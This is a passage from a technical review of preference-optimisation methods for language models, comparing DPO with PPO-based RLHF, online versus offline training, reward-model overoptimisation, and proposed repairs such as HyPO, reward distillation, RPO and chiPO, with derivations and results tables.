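Safe tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16 percentage points but was barely necessary for PPO. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's gain to a closer match between the reference model and the preference data, which would fit with DPO doing worse when the data don't cover what the model writes. Some of the gain may also come from safe tuning itself, since it teaches a model to give safe answers.

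Their main comparison on this dataset overstates DPO's lack of helpfulness. It uses the DPO run with a safety rate of 95.8 per cent, which was trained without pairs of two safe responses. Helpfulness decided the label only in those pairs, so the run had little data from which to learn helpfulness. The run that kept them was more helpful than PPO trained from the Alpaca model (2.46 against 1.69), though much less safe. With the same safe tuning, PPO was still more helpful than every DPO run and as safe as the safest one.

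### Quality falls without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy can find responses that the reward model overrates and produce more and more of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model that stood in for people. The gold model labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy, and they tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy. DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, which might seem to give it an advantage that no amount of PPO tuning could remove.

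It over-optimises anyway, as the 2024 summarisation experiments described earlier showed. Rafailov and colleagues saw signs of this almost immediately in their 1-billion-parameter model. They fitted the models' win rates with a formula that earlier work had established for RLHF:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π, π_ref).

Here R is the gain in true reward, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When b is positive, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). This predicts that the whole gain is lost once the policy's KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula fitted the DPO results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The similar curves are therefore weak evidence that over-optimisation has the same cause in both methods.

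Rafailov and colleagues suspect a different cause in DPO, which is that many policies have equally low loss when the data leave out most responses. In a toy test, they fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

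Among DPO models, loss and implicit reward accuracy, both standard training measurements, had little relation to the win rate. The implicit reward tracked response length most closely in smaller models and in those with a tight KL limit, which suggests that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Correcting for length changed how quality varied with KL divergence but did not stop quality from declining.

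These experiments included no two-stage RLHF runs, so they establish that DPO can over-optimise, not that it does so more than RLHF.

### The same loss, with fresh samples

PPO and DPO differ in almost everything, including their loss functions, which complicates a direct comparison. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in loss by using the IPO loss throughout. For the offline runs, they trained the policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. For the online runs, they first used those pairs to train a preference model, which predicts the winner of a comparison, and then trained the policy on its own fresh samples, labelled by that model. The policy and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label the original pairs and evaluate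 the results.

Online training reached a higher peak quality than offline training on all four datasets and generally did better at equal KL divergence. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and chatbot conversations. Quality eventually fell with both methods. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so uneven tuning in this study would have favoured offline training.

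To test whether better data explained the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the updates are the same. In random order, the pairs did little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the chatbot conversations. Random order kept the same responses and labels but removed the match between each batch and the policy at that moment. The match didn't need to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a middle course, a semi-online form of DPO that updates the model supplying the samples every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1.

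The shuffling result is evidence that wider coverage doesn't explain the whole gap, but it depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler loss that only imitates the better of two responses, the shuffled data matched online training. With the IPO loss, policies of up to 11 billion parameters also gained more from the shuffled data on two of three tasks, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly.

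High-quality data did not help either. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. A likely reason is that the loss only ranks the two responses against each other. If the starting model would almost never write either of them, learning to rank them correctly may not change what it writes. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

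Displacement also appeared in these experiments. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell in every run, most steeply in the offline runs. Some of the fall therefore occurs even with a separate preference model and fresh samples, and training on fixed pairs makes it worse.

The last finding makes it harder to treat these runs as tests of the equivalence. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed just below 50 per cent but wrote better responses. At the optimum, a policy's implicit reward should rank responses much as its preference model does, and the preference models ranked 70 to 90 per cent of their training pairs correctly. The online policies must therefore have stopped far from the optimum. Since the equivalence applies only at the optimum, which neither kind of policy had reached, it doesn't rule out a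 gap between them.

### Can a reward model add anything?

Swamy and colleagues start from the result that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optima if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. They then argue that fresh samples labeled by the reward model are redundant in principle. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the preference data, so by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, its labels cannot add any information about those preferences beyond what the data contains.

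Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with offline and online DPO, using the same loss and settings for both. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, had one extra layer and was trained on the same human preferences. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether training used the full preference dataset or only a fraction of it.

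A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. Additional training alone doesn't easily explain this, because a second pass of offline DPO gained less. However, the online round used the offline policy as its new reference, which let the model move further from the original than the first penalty allowed. The online round also improved a score that combined the likelihood of the data with the KL penalty, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

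Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations:

- If redundant samples simply make optimisation easier, more of them should help further. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models gain because they can learn from more varied data, the benefit should disappear with narrow data. They replaced the dataset with samples from the starting policy alone, labelled by GPT-4o, and the online round still improved the offline policy.
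- If weak regularisation is to blame, a KL penalty on fresh samples should repair DPO. They point out that Song and colleagues' hybrid method, which adds one, closes only part of the gap.

The reward models' one clear advantage was that they predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, even when the held-out data resembled the training data. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of model whose reward was the sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, with no reference policy. It was less accurate than the separate reward model but more accurate than DPO, so both the token-by-token form of the reward and the reference policy seemed to reduce accuracy. The three kinds of model ranked in the same order when picking the best of many new summaries.

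### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them. A network tends to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even if it can also represent complicated ones. RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the data, then searches only for a policy that is optimal for that reward. DPO searches all policies, including those whose implicit rewards are complicated. They prove that DPO would match RLHF if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the models can express the resulting policy and reward. But the only practical way they know to impose that restriction is to train the reward model first. Shi and colleagues' result on sparse rewards is a worked example of the same idea.

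If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler, and the online round added only about one point to the win rate. They then returned to full summaries but defined quality as ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human-written summary, and that knowledge is also enough to write it out. The online round gave no improvement in this test.

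Both predictions came out right, which supports the hypothesis. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also nearly as good at picking the best summary, as one would expect if judging is simple. However, the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. Preferences between two summaries reveal little about the exact wording of a human summary for a different post, so the reward model may not have provided a useful training signal. An extra pass of offline DPO did raise the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the lack of improvement wasn't due to a ceiling. The two-word test is more convincing, but it leaves less room for any method to improve.

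In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge one version of the hypothesis, that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the model must learn to write good responses in order to judge them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3 per cent of test pairs and an explicit reward on 98.0 per cent, although the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct cycle. They attribute the usual weakness of implicit rewards to a reliance on particular tokens, so raising the reward for one wording may not raise it for a paraphrase.

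That account also fits the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L measures shared words, which puts a token-based reward at no disadvantage. But the Hamiltonian test doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' claim about policies. The DPO-trained model judges answers almost perfectly but can't produce a single correct one, which clearly shows that a good fit to preference data can fail to make a good policy.

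### Separating the samples from the reward model

In the most recent controlled comparison, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, with labels from a gold reward model. Three rounds of iterative DPO did better than offline DPO at both sizes. As in the other comparisons, the better-performing method had several advantages at once.

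| Comparison | Better result | Same loss on both sides? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | DPO | No | PPO had extra unlabelled prompts |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | PPO | No | PPO's reference moved during training |
| Xu and colleagues, code | PPO | No | PPO's reward came from test cases |
| Tang and colleagues | Online | Yes | More compute online, more tuning offline |
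| Swamy and colleagues | Online | Yes | Online pairs were the best and worst of 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Iterative | Yes | New samples in each of three rounds |

Some of these differences affect the equivalence. When PPO's reference moves, for example, the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near its starting point, so PPO and DPO have different objectives. Picking the best and worst of 25 samples also changes the data. With a perfect judge, the preferred response would on average be better than about 96 per cent of the policy's output, compared with 67 per cent for the better of two. Tang and colleagues found a gap without this selection, so selection can't fully explain the gap.

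Fresh samples and the extra model are the hardest differences to separate, because the online side has both in every preference-based comparison in the table. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit rewards were about 3 per cent less accurate than explicit ones on unfamiliar data. They also found that two rounds of iterative DPO raised a 2-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 10.1 to 13.9 with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 with labels from the implicit one. In that test, fresh samples alone therefore added about one point, and better labels added nearly three more.

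Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the explicit reward model is a key factor. Its preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than DPO's, and it ranked newly generated responses more accurately. However, their printed formula for DPO's probabilities omits β. If they also omitted it when measuring the probabilities, and β was below 1, DPO would have looked more overconfident than it was. The omission wouldn't affect the accuracy comparison, which depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward.

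Tang and colleagues' shuffling test suggests the opposite. The shuffled pairs already had labels from the separate preference model, yet with the IPO loss they were still a poor substitute for fresh samples. The findings are compatible if training needs both fresh samples and labels from a separate model. Tang and colleagues found that their policies could not rank their own samples better than chance, so a policy that labels its own fresh samples has little to learn from them. A separate model can provide better labels, but it helps most when it labels samples that the current policy would write.

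PPO also costs four to eight times as much to train with as DPO, according to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). The review cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8 per cent, while switching from DPO to PPO added 2.5 per cent. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably spend it on data instead. DPO remains in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes it as the step after supervised fine-tuning for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The largest policy in any of the same-preference comparisons had 11 billion parameters, so they offer little direct evidence about how the two methods compare in the strongest current models.

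## Repairs and what they reveal about the cause

If a missing constraint causes one of DPO's failures, restoring that constraint should remove that failure and leave the others in place. The toy problems from earlier sections let us check this exactly for each proposed repair. The language-model experiments give some idea of how much each failure matters in practice.

### A penalty on what the model writes

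Estimating the KL divergence in the RLHF objective requires sampling from the policy, which DPO never does. Song and colleagues had shown that a limit on this divergence would give DPO the same guarantee as RLHF. Nobody can list a language model's possible policies and filter out those beyond the limit, so they turned it into a penalty and minimise

L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π, π_ref).

They call the method hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). For each batch, it

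1. computes the DPO loss on the recorded pairs,
2. samples a new response to each prompt from the current policy,
3. computes log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each new response and treats it as a cost, and
4. updates the model to lower the DPO loss and to make costly responses less likely.

The cost-based update is a simple form of reinforcement learning, but it needs no reward model and no labels for the new responses.

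In the earlier example, where people compared A and B but never C, many policies tied for the lowest DPO loss. Even a tiny λ breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference, which rules out the one that nearly always chose C.

HyPO helps much less when every label for a pair favors the same response. With two responses and a uniform reference, KL(π, π_ref) can't exceed log 2, even when one response has probability zero. If β and λ are both 0.1, the combined loss keeps falling as the preferred response's probability approaches 1. An improvement from HyPO is therefore better evidence of drift onto uncompared responses than of infinite reward gaps.

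Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with one pass through the preference data and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

KL divergence clearly falls at both model sizes. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method. The new samples contain no information about people's preferences, so the gains most likely come from better regularisation. But the table has only one setting of each method, so it doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β or a shorter run would have improved as much.

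When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO, as measured by KL divergence. That test did not measure the quality of the summaries. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO's win rates on summaries were still lower than the PPO win rates other researchers had published. Restoring the KL penalty therefore seems to close only part of the gap, as Swamy and colleagues also concluded.

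### Fitting the policy to a reward model

HyPO leaves the target for each reward gap unbounded. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* instead supplies a finite target from an explicit reward model. Fisch and colleagues first train the reward model r on the preference pairs, then fit the policy's implicit reward to it by minimising

L_distill(π) = average of (r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2) − βh(y_1,y_2))².

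Here h is the same gap in log-ratios as in the IPO loss. Setting the reward to 1 for the recorded winner and 0 for the loser gives IPO, apart from a factor of two in β.

Distillation also lets developers stop training the reward model and the policy at different times, as they can in RLHF. If every label for a pair favors the same response and reward-model training stops at a finite reward difference, the optimal policy still gives the other response some probability, no matter how long the policy is trained.

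Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser of this loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward model. A loss of zero on every pair determines every ratio of probabilities, and therefore the whole policy. The theorem doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, but it requires finite rewards, a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability, and training data that includes every pair of possible responses to each prompt.

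No real dataset is that diverse. Fisch and colleagues suggest the natural choice of reusing the preference pairs for distillation, but this leaves the probabilities of uncompared responses as unconstrained as before. Developers could add pairs of other responses, which the reward model can score without new labels, but those scores may be wrong.

To guard against a wrong reward model, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses a family of them. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case score, where the score under each reward model r_i is

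(average of r_i under π) − (average of r_i under π_ref) − β KL(π, π_ref).

Their Theorem 2 gives a procedure for finding the policy with the best worst-case score, which is to compute the optimal policy for each reward model and choose the one with the smallest KL(π_ref, π), the divergence averaged over the reference's responses. As printed, the theorem is incorrect for a finite family of reward models. Suppose one model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, another gives the reverse, the reference is uniform and β = 1. Any move away from the reference lowers the score under one of the models, so the best policy is the reference, with a worst-case score of 0. But the theorem's procedure is limited to the two models' optimal policies, which both have a worst-case score of −0.34. The theorem becomes correct if the family also includes every weighted average of its members. The equal average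 in this example gives A and B the same reward, so its optimal policy is the reference.

In training, the pessimistic version adds γ KL(π_ref, π) to the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy currently fits best. Adding the same penalty directly to the DPO loss gives *pessimistic DPO*, which needs no reward model. This penalty goes to infinity as the probability of any response goes to zero, so unlike HyPO's, it always prevents the optimal policy from becoming certain, though the policy may still come very close. For one unanimous pair with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 (γ's value at the end of the main training runs), the optimal policy still favors the preferred response by about six trillion to one.

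### Biased and unbiased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries. They relabelled the pairs with an "oracle" reward model, which they also used to score the results. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs that were deliberately biased by length. The longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the set, compared with 61 per cent in the full data. They tried seven values of the penalty weight for each method.

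When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method with distillation scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO. Distillation from a single reward model did best when the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, so the penalty on its own doesn't explain their success.

A finite target doesn't fully explain it either, because IPO also has one. Unlike IPO, a reward model can give a smaller target to a close pair than to an obvious one. It can also apply what it learned from other pairs. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

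The best results with the most misleading data came from five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. Building those subsets required knowing that length was the problem. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model gave no improvement.

Distillation improved much less on DPO when the preference data had no artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the distilled policy beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.6 per cent of comparisons and DPO beat it in 64.2 per cent. When the two policies were compared directly, each won 48.2 per cent. The ensemble version beat DPO by 49.7 to 46.9 per cent. IPO wasn't part of this comparison. Replacing infinite targets with finite ones seems to matter little on ordinary preference data, which is consistent with the near-tie between well-tuned DPO and IPO.

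### Imitation as a form of pessimism

Up to a constant, KL(π_ref, π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from the reference. That is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a similar term by asking which policy does best against an adversarial choice of reward. For each policy, they choose the reward that minimises

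L(r) + η × (average of r under π − average of r under a baseline policy),

and they also subtract the usual KL penalty inside the brackets. The chosen reward has to fit the comparisons reasonably well, but where the data leave room, it gives the policy's own responses a low value.

If the order of the two optimisations can be swapped, the best policy for each r is π_r, and its KL-penalised value is β log Z(x). Substituting the implicit reward for r then cancels the β log Z(x), just as in the derivation of DPO, and leaves

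L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + ηβ × (average of −log π(y|x) over baseline responses).

Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). They prove that its shortfall against any given policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. This holds as long as the data cover that policy and the baseline, even if they don't cover every other policy.

In the RPO experiments, the baseline is the preferred responses in the dataset. This prevents drift but not overconfidence. In the RPO paper's example, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and A beats B in the only comparison. The DPO loss permits a policy that gives C a probability of 0.5. RPO gives A a probability of 1, which eliminates C but is overconfident given a single label.

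The effect on displacement is more encouraging. In the three-token example, where people preferred "a b" to "b c", DPO tended towards always writing "a a". With any positive η, the loss is instead lowest when a and b are equally likely and c never appears. The probability of "a b" then tends to 0.25, the highest that a bag-of-words model can give it. A small η might take a long time to have this effect, because DPO's push towards "a a" is stronger at first.

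Liu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that β only scales the DPO gradient, whereas η changes its direction. This is exact for one pair, but in a dataset with many pairs, β also changes the pairs' relative weights, and therefore the direction of the total gradient.

They tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with η = 0.005. The preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO won 56 per cent of comparisons with DPO for one model and 54 per cent for the other, but there were only 150 comparisons for each model, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2, RPO's length-adjusted score was 23.3 against DPO's 21.2 for the first model, and 15.5 against 15.4 for the second. Stopping the fall in the preferred responses' probability therefore improved quality modestly at most, which suggests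 that much of the fall was harmless on these tasks.

Other pessimistic methods estimate uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models and weakens the updates on uncertain pairs. The method outperformed DPO in a test with GPT-2 Medium. It can limit the damage from doubtful labels, but its loss still has no term for responses that don't appear in any pair.

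### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 0.1. This adds only 1.15 to KL(π, π_ref), because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The same change adds about 5,000 to the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference.

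The chi-squared divergence is also a better measure of how far to trust a learned reward. The average reward error under the policy equals the average, under the reference, of the error multiplied by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(average squared error × average squared ratio),

with both averages under the reference. The average squared ratio is exactly 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A policy with a small chi-squared divergence can therefore rely on a reward model that is accurate on the reference's responses. A small KL divergence gives no such assurance.

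Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, penalises both divergences. Writing z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the optimal policy now satisfies

r(x,y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels within each pair, so the main change to the DPO loss is to replace log z with z + log z. The KL part is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, where this formula fails. The method also clips the difference in implicit rewards to between −2R and 2R, where the true reward lies between 0 and R. When a pair's labels are unanimous, clipping stops the loss from widening the difference once it reaches 2R.

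Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy can't make any response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

The guarantee for χPO needs much weaker coverage than the one for DPO. For any policy π*, let C be the average of π*/π_ref over responses drawn from π*. With a suitable β and n comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected reward of the χPO policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

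V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. Only π* has to be well covered. The bound is loose, since e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, and the best β depends on C, which developers don't know.

The bound V matters because, with the new loss and β = 1, the policy (0.073, 0.027, 0.900) still fits the comparisons of A and B perfectly while choosing C nine times in ten. The theorem excludes this policy because it covers only policies whose implicit rewards differ by at most V across all responses, including those that no one has compared. With V = 2 log 3, χPO could give C a probability of at most 0.18, compared with 0.33 for DPO under the same restriction. The stronger penalty and the bound both help limit C's probability, but the loss on recorded pairs enforces neither for C.

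### When the reward model is wrong

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the fitted reward is wrong and optimisation can't reveal the error. Their reference policy gives a0 a probability of 0.5, a1 and a2 0.005 each, and a3 0.49. Only two reward functions are possible. Both give a0 a reward of 0.5 and a3 a reward of 0, but one gives a1 a reward of 1 and a2 a reward of 0, and the other gives the reverse. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13 per cent chance that neither a1 nor a2 appears in the data, in which case the data can't distinguish the two reward functions.

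Suppose a1 is the good response but the fitted reward favours a2. With β = 0.1, DPO gives a2 a probability of 0.60 and has an expected true reward of 0.20, below the untrained reference's 0.26. χPO gives a2 a probability of only 0.03, concentrates on the safe response a0, and raises the expected true reward to 0.47. A heavier penalty helps DPO, but it reaches only 0.42 even at the best β. Two-stage RLHF with the same reward model and a KL penalty would return the same policy as DPO. χPO therefore fixes a weakness that DPO and RLHF share, without bringing DPO any closer to RLHF.

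Adding a supervised loss on the reference's responses doesn't solve this problem. The policies for the two rewards are identical except that the probabilities of a1 and a2 are swapped. The reference gives these two responses equally often, so the supervised loss is the same for both policies. The average of the two rewards would have a lower loss and would lead to a policy that nearly always chooses a0, but it isn't one of the available rewards. The theorem on pessimistic distillation has the same gap. Liu and colleagues' proof avoids it by assuming something similar to convexity, which makes such averages available. Huang and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for language models. A large network may be able to represent these averages, though, so the objection is strongest for limited policy classes.

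Their experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with the same learning rate for both methods and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

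χPO clearly survives long training and a small β much better. But the same β gives χPO a stronger total penalty, so the rows don't compare equally constrained policies. At the best setting in the table, the two methods are effectively tied. On this task, the stronger penalty mainly protects developers who train for too long or choose β badly, and stopping DPO early achieves much the same result.

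The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, which may be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for a fixed dataset to cover the best policy, whatever method learns from it.

### New labels on the model's own responses

Online and iterative DPO address the lack of coverage directly, because each new set of comparisons includes responses from the current policy. In the earlier example, the reference gives a response once in 10,000 times, but a faulty reward raises its probability to 69 per cent. Only one in 5,000 pairs drawn from the reference compares that response with a different one, so a fixed dataset can easily miss it. If the trained policy supplies the next set of pairs, 43 per cent of them make such a comparison, and the new labels soon correct the error.

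Xiong and colleagues analyse this process for rewards that are weighted sums of d features. In each round, their algorithm fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and computes the optimal KL-penalised policy for that reward. This policy generates one response in each new pair. If the original data already have good coverage, the reference policy generates the other. Otherwise, the other response comes from a second policy, chosen to make the comparison as informative as possible while staying within a KL limit of the first.

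The uncertainty of a new comparison is measured by how little the earlier ones reveal about the same combination of features. A lemma shows why exploration can end. With d = 100 features and an initial uncertainty of at most 1, the uncertainty can exceed 0.5 for only about 2,300 comparisons, however many responses the model could write.

Xiong and colleagues also keep the original reference policy throughout. Some iterative methods replace it with the latest policy after each round, which gradually removes the penalty. If the reward stayed the same, T rounds would give the same policy as one round with β divided by T. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their approach reached a win rate of 34.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and their methods outperformed ordinary DPO.

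*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO without deliberate exploration, where each round uses pairs sampled from the current policy. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy lies in a region around the target where every policy has better coverage, so the next update has a smaller error. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows in proportion to log(1/ε). In the worst case, any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constants and the coverage factor common to both.

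The lower bound also applies to two-stage RLHF if its reward model learns only from those original pairs. Sampling new responses during reinforcement learning doesn't change this, because the reward model's labels add no information about people's preferences. Achieving the faster rate requires new judgements from people or some other informed source. Online DPO with such labels can therefore outperform two-stage RLHF, the method DPO was meant to imitate. The theorem doesn't explain why fresh samples helped in the experiments of Tang and colleagues and of Swamy and colleagues, where the labels came from a reward model trained on the old data.

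New labels also change how a method should treat uncertainty. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) presents an offline and an online objective that handle over-optimisation in seemingly opposite ways. The online objective favours rewards under which the next policy would have a high value. This optimism would be dangerous with a fixed dataset, because nothing would correct the estimate for an overrated response. In the online setting, the optimism leads the policy to try that response, and the next labels show whether the estimate was too high. Huang and colleagues point to a related online method that reverses the sign of the supervised term and has a guarantee without the convexity assumption.

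### What each repair costs

Ordinary DPO needs none of the three things in the table below.

| Repair | Samples from the policy | Separate reward model | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Yes | No | No |
| Reward distillation | No | Yes | No |
| Supervised term (RPO) | No | No | No |
| χPO | No | No | No |
| Online DPO, people as judges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online DPO, reward model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |

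RPO, χPO, IPO, CPO and AuxDPO change only the training loss, so like DPO they don't need a reward model, a value network (a further model that PPO uses to estimate expected reward) or responses generated during training. But each has at least one more setting to tune or a different objective. HyPO also avoids the reward model and value network, but it generates responses during training, which is slow.

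Unlike DPO, reward distillation needs more than one training stage. The reward model only has to score each response once, before policy training starts. Developers can run this scoring in parallel, and it is much faster than generating responses. The reward model can be larger than the policy because developers don't need it after training.

Online DPO gives up more of DPO's simplicity than the other repairs do. If people judge the responses, training has to wait for each new round of labels. Xiong and colleagues note that some developers have repeated the process about once a week. Using a reward model instead removes the wait but brings back the extra model and the sampling. Online DPO is then simpler than PPO mainly in its update, which needs no value network.
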